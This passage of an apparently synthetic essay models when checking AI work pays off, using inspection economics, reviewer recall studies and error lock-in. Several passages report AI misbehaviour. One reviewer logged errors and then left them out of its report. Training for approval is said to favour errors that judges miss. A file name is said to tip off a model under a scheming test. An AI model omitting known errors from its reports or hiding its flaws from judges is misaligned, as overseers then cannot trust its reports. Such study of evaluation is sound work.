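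That cost is hard to estimate even in a factory. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the logic of the formula but points out that the cost of accepting a defective part is mostly damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. The cost also depends on where the defect is found. A bad part disrupts work if found at assembly, means taking the product apart if found at the final test, and may injure a customer if found later.

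Papadakis, who supervised quality and inspection technology at a manufacturer, stresses a different condition, that the supplier's process must be in statistical control (its defect rate is stable apart from chance) and someone must monitor it continuously. Suppose the television maker's supplier has one bad day in a hundred, when 5% of its circuits are defective. The average defect rate is about 0.065%, well below the 1% threshold, but on the bad day each $0.30 test would save $1.50 on average. AI error rates can also jump when a provider updates the model or a user gives it a new kind of task.

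So even with "no inspection", the company has to look at enough parts to know that the process is stable, as SPC for Excel explains. Samples are useful for that, but they are a poor way to remove rare defects. Baudin considers a supplier with three defective parts in the last million, delivering a thousand a day. With no inspection, a batch has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 260 parts from each batch raises that only to 99.7%, and reaching 99.9% requires inspecting 760. But at that level of quality, a single defect is strong evidence that the supplier's process has changed, so Baudin advises responding to one by inspecting everything until quality recovers.

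A company also needs evidence before it stops checking. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule of thumb that the number of checks needed to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below some level is about three divided by that level, provided the checks find no errors. That is about 300 circuits for the television maker and 6,000 transactions for the store. If the checks catch only 80% of errors, the company needs a quarter more of them.

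Lijo's experiment with company briefs provided enough evidence in one case to decide whether to check an AI's drafts. A full check of a brief took 27 minutes and a missed error lost 600 minutes, so checking saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained errors. The AI that wrote the drafts made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%. Its drafts therefore didn't need review at those stakes, but establishing this required checking 140 briefs.

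Ideally, a process becomes reliable enough that inspection can stop. Papadakis looked at manufacturing cases where Deming's rule called for inspecting everything and found that this saved money, but in several of them the process never improved enough for inspection to end. A company that starts checking AI work as a temporary measure may likewise have to keep paying for it permanently.

### Adding recall

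The rule also assumes that an inspection catches every defect. A check with recall r prevents an average loss of only er(H − P). If the checker raises no false alarms and the rework is sound, checking pays when

e > V/(r(H − P))

This is Deming's rule when the check catches every error. If the check catches only half of the errors, the error rate has to be twice as high before the check is worth doing.

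Suppose the department store's check catches only 40% of mistakes. The threshold rises from 0.0005 to 0.25/(0.4 × 500) = 0.00125, which is above the actual error rate of 0.001. The check still costs $0.25 but now saves an average of only $0.20, so the store should stop checking.

The store would be right to drop the check, but each transaction would still have an expected cost of $0.50 from mistakes. Checking isn't worth its cost when the work has very few errors or when the checker can't find them. If the checker can't find them, it may be better not to delegate the work to the AI. If a clerk could process the transactions without mistakes for $0.30 more per transaction than the AI costs, the clerk would be cheaper than the AI with or without the check.

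The difference can be large at higher stakes. In the $1,000 task from the worked example, suppose the AI errs 10% of the time, a person errs 1% of the time, and an error does $60,000 of harm. A $200 check that caught only 3% of errors would not be worth doing, because it would prevent only about $177 of loss. But using the draft unchecked has an expected cost of $6,000, compared with $1,600 for doing the task by hand.

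Under the simple formula, the original check is worthwhile once an error costs more than $3,500. Counting false alarms and mistakes in rework raises that threshold to about $4,100.

*The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* models production lines with several stages and finds that inspectors' error rates can substantially change how many inspection stations a line should have and where they should go. Random variation in an inspector's performance made little difference. If that carries over to AI work, a good estimate of a reviewer's average recall is more useful than detailed knowledge of the random variation around it. But average recall may change with the share of AI outputs that contain errors. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* (1995) models inspectors who become stricter or more lenient as the share of defective items changes.

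### Two thresholds from medicine

Doctors face a version of this problem when they suspect a disease. They can withhold treatment, treat at once, or order a test and act on the result. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two probabilities of disease that separate these choices. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the testing threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the test-treatment threshold. The test is worth doing only between the two. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes each threshold as the point where testing and the alternative have the same expected value.

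For AI work, the disease is an error in the draft, and the treatment is to redo the task by hand. The user can therefore use the draft as it is, check it, or throw it away and do the task. Let D stand for P + hH, the full cost of doing the task by hand, including the person's own errors. Setting the expected costs equal gives a lower threshold of

(V + fD) / (r(H − D) + fD)

and an upper threshold of

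((1 − f)D − V) / ((1 − r)(H − D) + (1 − f)D)

The next table applies them to the worked example, with its $200 check and recall of 0.8.

| Harm per error | Use the draft unchecked if e is below | Do the task by hand if e is above |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 7.9% | 45% |
| $20,000 | 1.7% | 19% |
| $60,000 | 0.6% | 10% |
| $200,000 | 0.2% | 6.3% |

Higher stakes lower both thresholds. An AI that errs on 10% of drafts is worth using with a check when an error costs $5,000 or $20,000, but not when it costs $200,000. An AI that errs on 1% needs no check when an error costs $5,000, but does need one at $200,000.

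A more accurate check instead moves the two thresholds in opposite directions, so checking is worthwhile over a wider range of error rates. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* notes the same effect when it applies the thresholds to malaria in rural Burkina Faso. At a harm of $60,000, a recall of 0.95 widens the range for checking from 0.6–10% to 0.5–30%, while a recall of 0.5 narrows it to 1.0–4.3%. Below a recall of about 0.18 there is no range left, so the user should either use the draft as it is or do the task by hand, whatever the error rate.

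Most of that change is at the upper end. Recall has a large effect on which tasks the user should keep and little effect on which drafts are reliable enough to use unchecked. People tend to talk about review in roughly the opposite way, as a means of tidying up work they have already decided to delegate.

The thresholds use one error rate and one harm, so they can mislead when the two are correlated. *The threshold model revisited* extends the medical model to cases where the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are not independent. For AI work, suppose half of a company's tasks are easy, with an error rate of 2% and $1,000 of harm per error, and half are hard, with an error rate of 18% and $19,000 of harm per error. Multiplying the average error rate by the average harm gives an expected loss of $1,000 per unchecked task. The true figure is $1,720, nearly all of it from the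 hard tasks. Separate thresholds for easy and hard tasks would be better.

### How long to check

Deming's rule covers which items to inspect and assumes each inspection is a fixed procedure. Someone reviewing a document can also stop partway, but Lijo's AI reviewer rarely did. When told how often the drafts were wrong, it looked up either none or all of the nine lines in 96% of reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% or more it checked every line in every review. It switched from checking nothing to checking everything near the break-even error rate of 4.5%, as Deming's rule would recommend.

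But partial checks still saved time overall. With an error rate of 5%, a single three-minute lookup, which caught 32% of errors, saves 9.6 minutes on average, for a net gain of 6.6 minutes. A full check of nine lookups saves 30 minutes but takes 27, for a net gain of three. Doing one lookup would therefore have saved the reviewer only a few minutes per brief compared with doing all nine or none.

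Finding the best stopping point requires a guess about how recall grows with time. A common one comes from search theory, which began with the problem of finding targets at sea and which Koopman (1957) helped to found. If each hour of searching finds the same fraction of whatever is left to find, recall after s hours is

r(s) = 1 − exp(−as)

where a measures how quickly errors turn up. With a = 0.5, each hour finds 39% of the remaining errors, so recall is 39% after one hour, 63% after two and 86% after four.

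If an hour of checking costs c, and there are again no false alarms or mistakes in rework, the expected cost of checking for s hours is

cs + eP + e(H − P)exp(−as)

The first term is the checker's time. The second is there because every faulty draft costs at least P, whether or not the checker catches it. The third is the extra loss from errors the checker misses. The checker should stop when the next few minutes would cost as much as they are likely to save. Setting the derivative to zero gives

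s = ln(ae(H − P)/c)/a

or no checking at all if ae(H − P) is less than c.

Suppose a is 0.5, a tenth of drafts are faulty, and an hour of checking costs $100. If a missed error costs $10,000 more than a caught one, the best check lasts 3.2 hours. If it costs $100,000 more, the best check lasts 7.8 hours, which is only 4.6 hours longer for stakes that are ten times higher. The expected extra loss that remains after checking is c/a, or $200, in both cases.

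In Lijo's model, the share of drafts that still contain an error after checking is c/(a(H − P)), which does not depend on e, the AI's error rate. At the higher stakes, this share is 0.2% whether the AI gets 10% of drafts wrong or 5%. A more reliable AI saves the checker time but doesn't make the finished work more reliable, because a sensible checker responds by checking less. The finished work improves only when the AI's error rate falls below 0.2%, at which point the checker should stop checking altogether.

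Making errors easier to find improves the finished work. If clear sources or better tests raised a from 0.5 to 1, the best check at the higher stakes would take 4.6 hours instead of 7.8, and the share of drafts with a missed error would halve.

The formula also depends on the checker's estimate of e, and when the checker is unsure, it is cheaper to guess too high than too low. At the higher stakes, a checker who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 10% stops after 3.2 hours. That saves $460 of checking but adds $1,800 of expected harm, for a net loss of about $1,340. A checker who believes the rate is 10% when it is 1% wastes about $280.

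Lijo's AI reviewer showed the same pattern. When told that 3% of drafts were wrong, when 30% actually were, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, it let no errors through. The false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused harm valued at about 135 minutes in the experiment. Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

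Koopman originally studied how to divide a fixed amount of searching among several places, and his solution also applies to a reviewer dividing a day among several drafts. For example, a reviewer might have eight hours for two drafts, each with a 10% chance of containing an error. Missing the error would cost an extra $100,000 in the first draft and an extra $10,000 in the second. Splitting the time equally leaves an expected loss of about $1,490. Spending 6.3 hours on the first and 1.7 on the second leaves about $860, the lowest possible total, because another minute of checking would then reduce the expected loss by the same amount on either draft.

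### High stakes and the recall ceiling

All these results depend on the exponential curve. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) extended Koopman's theory because that curve, though fairly realistic for many military searches, has definite drawbacks elsewhere. Under the curve, the hundredth hour of checking finds the same fraction of the remaining errors as the first. This assumption is weak for AI work because easy errors turn up first, so the errors that survive a long check are likely to be unusually well hidden.

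The share of missed errors may instead fall more slowly, as 1/(1 + as). *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses both curves. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of discovery through AI, has the rate at which a verifier accepts invalid results fall in a similarly slow way as the verifier uses more computing power. In that model, verification effort should rise when invalid candidates are common and when few new valid ones are left to find.

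A recall ceiling is worse than a slow decline. If this kind of check cannot detect 10% of errors, recall follows 0.9 × (1 − exp(−as)), which never exceeds 0.9. The next table uses the same values of a, e and c as before and gives the best checking time for each curve and the expected extra loss that remains.

| Extra cost of a missed error (H − P) | Exponential curve | Slower curve | Exponential curve with a ceiling of 0.9 |
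|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3.2 hours, $200 left | 2.5 hours, $450 left | 3.0 hours, $300 left |
| $100,000 | 7.8 hours, $200 left | 12.1 hours, $1,400 left | 7.6 hours, $1,200 left |
| $1,000,000 | 12.4 hours, $200 left | 42.7 hours, $4,500 left | 12.2 hours, $10,200 left |

The three columns are similar at low stakes, where a reviewer could work for years without learning which curve applies, but they differ widely at high stakes. With the slower curve, the reviewer should check for much longer and accept a loss that grows with the square root of the stakes. The ceiling barely changes the best checking time, because extra hours can't reveal the invisible errors. The loss from those errors grows in proportion to the stakes, and at $1,000,000 it makes up $10,000 of the $10,200 that remains.

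Search theory offers no good rule for when to stop checking. Iida (1984), who studied searches that cost money, concluded that a searcher should continue until detection if the reward is large enough. A reviewer can't follow that policy because most drafts contain no error, and a reviewer who has found nothing after twelve hours can't tell a sound draft from one with an error that this kind of check will never reveal.

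The ceiling on recall also determines whether high-stakes work is worth delegating. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, or $1,000, that person errs 1% of the time, and the checker always stops at the best moment. With a ceiling of 0.8, doing the task by hand is cheaper once an error costs more than about $25,000. With a ceiling of 0.9, the figure rises to about $61,000. With a ceiling of 0.95, delegating is cheaper however much an error costs. If the ceiling is below about 0.91, doing the task by hand is cheaper when the stakes are high enough, no matter how long the checker spends. This is the same threshold as when the price of the check was fixed.

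A different kind of check can help if it can find errors that the first kind can't. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI review in the main US food-aid programme. The simulated AI could not detect some types of error. When it flagged every error it could detect, AI review alone succeeded in 21 jurisdictions, while combining it with ordinary review succeeded in 27, because the ordinary reviewers could find errors in cases that the AI had not flagged.

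We can estimate the value of a second kind of check from the table. At stakes of $1,000,000, another hour of the original check is worth no more than the $100 it costs, while a second kind of check that caught half of the invisible errors would be worth $5,000.

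## How often errors get past the checker

Recall is the share of faulty outputs that a check catches, and the worked examples used assumed values of 80% or 90%. Researchers measure recall by planting known errors in documents, sending the documents out for review and counting how many the reviewers report. People score far below 80% on these tests, and AI systems' scores vary widely with the kind of error.

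### Human reviewers

In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Nobody found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports affected how many weaknesses reviewers found.

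In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) describe a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers with nine major errors apiece. On average, they found 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of them. Some reviewers received training after the first paper, but it barely helped. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, also concludes that training may improve error detection slightly.

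These figures give the share of errors found, whereas r in the delegation rule is the share of faulty outputs caught. The two are equal if each faulty output contains one error. If a paper contains nine errors and a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each, independently of the others, the reviewer has a 95% chance of noticing at least one. That is good enough if the reviewer rejects the paper and somebody redoes the work from scratch. If the author corrects only the errors the reviewer listed, about six remain.

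Reviewers don't always reject a faulty paper. One of the planted errors was biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject them.

### AI reviewers

The first large test of AI checkers on genuine mistakes used SPOT, a collection of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged in a correction or retraction (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*). The best model, OpenAI's o3, found only 21.1% of the errors, and just 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. No other model found more than about 10%.

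Those models date from spring 2025, and newer ones do much better on planted errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers from eight scientific fields. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers.

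| Study | Errors | Best reviewer | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Genuine, ten fields | o3 | 21% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted, eight fields | GPT-5.5 in a system called OpenAIReview | 72% |
| Litvak | Planted, psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Planted, astrophysics | Skepthical, which combines several models with checking tools | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Planted, machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81% |

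Better models probably explain much of the rise, but the tests also differ. The errors in SPOT were ones the papers' own authors had missed, and planted errors may be easier to find. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) includes a small audit of 50 planted contradictions, which suggests that they don't always resemble genuine mistakes. Recall remains low for some systems. In *ProReviewer* (2026), which used 115 papers with one planted error each, the best reviewer, which ran on a small model, caught 27%. It had noted some of the missed errors in its working log but left them out of the review.

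Recall varies widely by kind of error, which a single figure doesn't show. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught about 80% of numerical errors but only 18% of citation errors, such as citing a paper for something it doesn't contain. Skepthical caught 47% of the citation errors because it has to open the cited papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was also allowed to download them but never did.

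The checker's instructions also affect how many errors it catches. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked Claude Code for a referee report in one sentence, it read the astrophysics papers and caught 29% of the errors. With about 6,000 words of instructions, the same agent wrote and ran scripts to test the numbers, and caught 61%. A manager who knows which model checked the work, but not how it was instructed, therefore doesn't know whether it catches closer to 30% or 60% of errors.

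### False alarms

Recall figures are hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Litvak didn't measure one, though the systems that found more planted errors also tended to make more comments. Zubeldia and colleagues had the reviewers examine clean copies of the papers, then used AI judges and software to assess what they flagged. For most systems, under 10% of the flags were clearly false. Mathematical flags were false more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

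Those percentages are shares of flags, so they can't be used as f, which is a share of sound outputs. Skepthical raised 106 flags on 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only three were clearly false. But a reader who rejected every flagged paper would have rejected nearly all of them, because real papers have many small faults. The false-alarm rate depends on who decides which flags are serious and how they decide.

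Users of OpenAIReview had the same difficulty. Of the 283 comments they disliked, Nguyen and colleagues classed 39% as false positives, 17% as trivial and 15% as unreasonable demands for detail.

Even checking against an expert's answer key can lead to correct answers being rejected. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics and compared their answers with experts' solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several problems wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

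The term for rework, kh, assumes that a person redoing a rejected task makes errors at their usual rate, but that rate can be much higher when the task was rejected because their answer differed from the AI's. Suppose an AI gets 2% of answers wrong, an expert independently gets 5% wrong, and the expert checks by solving each problem and comparing. Their answers differ on nearly 7% of problems, and the AI is right in about 72% of those cases. If the expert's answer always prevails, 5% of the final answers are wrong, compared with 2% if nobody had checked. The expert should therefore recheck both answers when they differ.

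As the AI improves, false alarms also make up a larger share of the checker's rejections. In the $1,000 task, 36% of the outputs the checker rejected were sound when the AI erred 10% of the time. If the AI errs 1% of the time and the checker stays the same, 86% of the rejected outputs are sound.

### When errors become rare

A checker may miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, because people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it seldom appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 demonstration by Wolfe and colleagues, who used an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Out of 1,000 images, the number of missed targets would therefore fall from 35 to three, only about a twelvefold drop despite a fiftyfold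 drop in targets.

Later experiments have confirmed the effect many times. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no reliable effect on searchers' ability to tell targets from other things, but it greatly increased the amount of evidence they wanted before reporting a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Small studies tended to report the largest effects, a sign of publication bias, so the true figure may be lower. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a simpler explanation based on an experiment with 60 people: searchers miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander.

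Training and experience don't seem to remove the effect, since radiologists and airport screeners show it too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

The same shift could affect someone who reviews an AI's drafts and finds nothing wrong for weeks. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%. If the reviewer's recall stays at 0.8, missed errors per thousand drafts fall from 20 to two. If recall drops to 0.5, they fall only to five, a fourfold improvement instead of a tenfold one. The recall needed to match a person's own work also falls as the AI improves, because it is roughly 1 − h/e, where h is the person's error rate and e is the AI's.

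Some of the shift is sensible, since a checker has less to gain from a long search when errors are rare. It becomes a problem when an error would do enough harm to justify the long search anyway. These experiments used images, so it is uncertain how large the shift is when people read code or contracts. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when searchers learned after each image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI drafts rarely get feedback that quickly, so the shift may be smaller for them than in the laboratory.

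The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to counteract. Wolfe's group tried several remedies, including slowing searchers down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that the only one that worked, inserting bursts of common targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. The equivalent for AI work would be an occasional batch of drafts with many planted errors. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

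### Adding more checkers

Two checkers who each catch 80% of errors will together catch 96% if their misses are unrelated. But suppose that 10 errors in every 100 are invisible to all checkers of this kind. Each checker then catches 80 of the other 90 and misses a ninth of them. If their misses among those 90 are unrelated, both checkers miss only about one of them, so together they catch 89% of all errors, and adding more checkers of the same kind can't raise the total above 90%.

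In general, if b is the invisible share and the checkers' other misses are independent, n checkers who each have recall r catch

(1 − b)(1 − (1 − r/(1 − b))ⁿ)

The next table applies this to the $1,000 task. Each checker costs $200 and independently rejects 5% of sound outputs, and a single rejection sends an output back.

| Checkers | Recall if all misses were independent | Recall if 10% of errors are invisible | Break-even harm if 10% are invisible |
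|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | $60,000 |
| 2 | 96% | 88.9% | $150,000 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.9% | $79,000 |

If two checkers missed errors independently, delegation would be the better choice however much an error cost. With the shared blind spot, delegation is better only if an error costs less than about $150,000. Adding a third checker lowers that threshold, because the extra fee and false alarms outweigh the one additional error caught per thousand tasks.

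In tests, using more checkers caught more errors, but not as many as it would have if the checkers' misses had been independent. Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview with six models, which individually caught 33% to 72% of the planted errors. Together they caught 83%, but would have caught over 99% if their misses had been independent. The eleven systems that Litvak lists would together have missed about one error in 6,500 under the same assumption, but pooling all the systems still left seven of the 100 errors undetected.

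All seven were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, along with its disclosures about registering the study in advance. Without that information, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. Every remaining sentence could be true, so a reviewer who only checks those sentences would find no error.

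A checklist of what a paper must contain ought to help reviewers catch omissions, but it has to do more than remind them what to look for. Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on reporting checklists probably make little or no difference to how complete the published papers are.

People and AI systems also comment on different parts of a paper. In a study of 70 machine-learning papers, Nguyen and colleagues found that human reviewers and three AI systems commented on the same seven or so paragraphs per paper. Only people commented on another nine, and only the AI systems on about fifteen more. People raised most of the concerns about novelty and the paper as a whole, while the AI systems concentrated on technical details. Nobody checked whether all these comments were correct, but the small overlap suggests that a person and an AI would miss fewer of the same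 problems than two people or two copies of the same AI would.

### Whether AI errors are harder to spot

Most of the tests above used papers written by people. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give five reasons to expect that errors in AI-generated research will be harder for reviewers to find. They focus on alignment research by AI systems that make honest mistakes and aren't trying to sabotage anything.

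The first, optimisation pressure, is the critics' objection to Leike's plan: training for approval favours errors that judges don't notice. Benchmarks of planted errors can't test this directly, because no training selected those errors to look right. But Litvak unintentionally ran a similar test. The first batch of errors was so easy for the models to catch that it soon stopped being a useful test. After Litvak made the errors harder over a few rounds, the best model caught 71%. If one researcher can make errors that much harder to catch in a few rounds of revision, sustained training for approval could plausibly make them harder still.

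Bowkis and colleagues also expect alien mistakes, which no human researcher would make and reviewers therefore don't look for. In their example, an AI tests whether another model is scheming but names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. The mistakes in *TheoPhysEval* were ones a human could also make. Two weaker agents applied formulas for five dimensions to a four-dimensional problem, which an expert would spot at once. Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer and subtler errors, such as taking its starting data from a related paper when the problem specified different data. These examples offer little evidence of alien mistakes, but they suggest that better models' errors are harder to spot.

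Another reason is that AI systems share weights and training data, so their errors are more correlated than those of different people. The evidence on AI reviewers partly supports this. Litvak ran the same models three times and found no additional errors. Son and colleagues had more success with o3, which found 18% of the errors in one run and 38% in four. Four independent reviewers with the same recall would have found 56%. A second copy of the same model can therefore help, but less than a second opinion should. (Correlated errors do further damage when the same AI does many tasks.)

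The volume of AI research could also overwhelm reviewers and make them rush. Bowkis and colleagues add that as the body of evidence grows, so does the number of hidden connections between results. AI reviewers can relieve the time pressure, since reviewing a paper with GPT-5.5 cost Litvak about 30 cents. But if all the reviews come from one or two models, the reviews will have hidden connections too.

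The last reason given is that some arguments may be impossible for humans to follow. This is a forecast about systems more capable than today's, and the review experiments can't show whether it is correct.

A direct test would give the same reviewers equal time with human-written and AI-written research, and count the naturally occurring errors they missed in each. None of the studies above does this, so the claim that AI errors are harder to spot is plausible but unmeasured. Even in human work, reviewers miss many errors, and medical reviewers miss about 70% of major planted ones. Science progresses anyway, because later experiments expose many of the mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but, like Carlsmith, point out that there may be no second try after a flawed safety assessment. This part of their argument would hold even if AI errors were no harder to spot than human ones.

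### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

In mathematics, a reviewer can trust an argument without following it if a proof assistant such as Lean has checked it. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step obeys fixed logical rules. Chandra and colleagues mention two famous problems that AI agents have settled with formal proofs, the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and the "dying percolation conjecture".

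When Lean accepts a complete proof with no added assumptions, the theorem follows from the definitions in the file and the standard axioms of mathematics. Lean catches effectively 100% of invalid steps. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on how persuasive the argument sounds, so optimising for human approval doesn't help an invalid proof pass.

Lean doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the one its readers care about. The percolation conjecture, for example, concerns a grid whose links are each open at random with some probability. An infinite connected cluster appears when that probability is above a critical value, and the conjecture is that there is none exactly at the critical value. If a slip in the definition made the critical value zero, the theorem would be that a grid with no open links has no infinite cluster. Lean would accept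 the proof, since the statement is true, but the proof would be worthless.

Software has the same problem. A programmer might prove that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order, but a program that always returns an empty list also meets that specification. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

A person therefore still has to read the definitions and the final statement, which may take up a page or two while the proof takes up hundreds. Suppose 10% of faulty outputs prove the wrong statement and the proof assistant catches all the others. Its recall is then 0.9, and running it again does not raise it. A person who reads only the statement and catches 80% of the mismatches raises the combined recall to 0.98.

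Partly automated checking lets more errors through. Skepthical tests numerical claims by running code, but when the module that does this missed an error, it was usually because it had not selected the faulty statement for checking. Of the 31 mathematical errors that Skepthical found in the astrophysics papers, its computer-algebra module identified seven, and language models reading the whole paper found most of the rest. Much other work, such as a strategy memo, contains no precise statement to prove.

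### Estimating recall for your own checker

Published figures are a poor substitute for measuring your own checker on your own tasks. The simplest method is to plant known errors in some outputs, mix those outputs with ordinary ones, count how many of the planted errors the checker catches, and then remove them all.

Small trials estimate recall only roughly. If a checker catches 16 of 20 planted errors, its estimated recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. In the $1,000 task, the break-even harm is about $20,000 if recall is 56% and has no limit if recall is 94%. If the checker catches 80 of 100 planted errors, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

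The share of errors a checker catches depends on the mix of errors. Zubeldia and colleagues planted roughly equal numbers of four types of error in the astrophysics papers, and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 61% of them. If 70% of the errors in another set of papers were citation errors and the rest were evenly divided among the other three types, the same detection rates would give an overall recall of about 36%. The planted errors also have to be real for the measured recall to be accurate. When Nguyen and colleagues audited 40 of theirs, they judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not to be errors.

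The other method uses the overlap between two checkers and needs no planted errors. Suppose Ana finds 20 errors in a report and Ben, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are also on Ana's list. Ana found 10 of Ben's 15, so her recall is about two-thirds. If her 20 errors are two-thirds of the total, the report contains about 30. Between them they found 25 different errors, so about five remain. In general, the estimated total is one checker's count multiplied by the other's, divided by the number of errors both found.

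Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them appear in a second catch. The calculation assumes that Ben is no more likely to find an error that Ana found than one she missed. In practice, some errors are easy for everyone to find, which makes the overlap between their findings too large and the estimated total too small.

Errors that neither checker can see bias the estimate further. Suppose a set of reports has 100 errors, 10 of them invisible to both checkers, and each checker finds 80. They will have about 71 in common, so the formula gives a total of 90. Since they have found 89 different errors between them, they would conclude that about one remains, when 11 do.

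Planting errors can reveal such a blind spot, but only if whoever plants them thinks of the right kind. Litvak discovered the problem with omissions only by deleting text as well as altering it. The main evidence for kinds of error that nobody has thought of is mistakes found after the work is in use. Son and colleagues assembled SPOT from such mistakes. A company that records each one, along with who checked the work and how, gradually learns which kinds of error its checks miss.

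## Whether a mistake can be undone, and how soon it is found

H is a fixed amount in the worked examples so far. In practice, H depends on whether someone finds the error while it can still be repaired or only after the loss is permanent.

### Discovery against lock-in

Suppose people discover errors at rate d and errors lock in at rate m, both per year. A rate of 52 means that the event takes a week on average. If neither event becomes more or less likely as time passes, discovery comes first with probability d/(d + m), so

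H = [d/(d + m)] × repair cost + [m/(d + m)] × permanent loss

Suppose an error costs $2,000 to repair, or $1 million once it has locked in, which takes a year on average. If discovery takes a week on average, one error in 53 locks in before it is found, and the expected cost, H, is about $21,000. If discovery takes a year, half of the errors lock in first and H is about $501,000. If it takes ten years, H is about $909,000, so an error that could be undone but goes unnoticed for that long is nearly as bad as an irreversible one.

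| Average time to discovery | Lock-in after a month on average | After a year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | $34,000 | $4,700 | $2,500 |
| A week | $190,000 | $21,000 | $5,800 |
| A month | $500,000 | $79,000 | $18,000 |
| A year | $920,000 | $500,000 | $170,000 |

In the $1,000 task with the $200 check, delegating was cheaper as long as an error cost less than $60,000. If errors can't be undone after a year, the cost stays below that limit only when people find missed errors within about 22 days on average. A company that takes two months should do the task by hand, even though the AI, the checker and the ratio of checking cost to production cost are the same.

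This formula depends only on the ratio of d to m, so halving the rate of lock-in is as good as doubling the rate of discovery. That is no longer true if the error also does damage every day until someone finds it or it locks in. The extra cost is the daily damage multiplied by the average time the error stays live, 1/(d + m), which faster discovery reduces but slower lock-in does not. At $500 a day, the extra cost is about $3,400 when discovery takes a week and $91,000 when it takes a year.

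Many mistakes become permanent on a fixed date. Suppose the company whose script deleted a son's customer records overwrites its backups after 30 days. If the company takes a week on average to discover such a deletion, it loses the records for good in about 1.4% of cases. If discovery takes a month on average, that rises to 37%. Keeping backups for 60 days reduces those figures to 0.02% and 14%.

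The hardest quantity to estimate is d, because it depends on the errors the checker missed, and whatever hid them from the checker may hide them from users too. If a tenth of them are never noticed in ordinary use and people find the rest within a week on average, H in the first example is about $119,000 rather than $21,000.

Retraction times in scientific publishing give some idea of how long mistakes take to find. Science Chronicle (2025) describes a study of COVID-19 research in which the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints, which authors post without peer review, and 139 days for journal papers. Readers can criticise a preprint publicly as soon as it appears. With those times and the costs above, H would be about $105,000 for a preprint and $356,000 for a journal paper. Peer review would then have to stop about 71% of faulty papers to make up for the slower correction.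 This comparison is rough because faults in preprints may be easier to spot and the medians leave out faulty papers that nobody has retracted.

### How much of an agent's work can be undone

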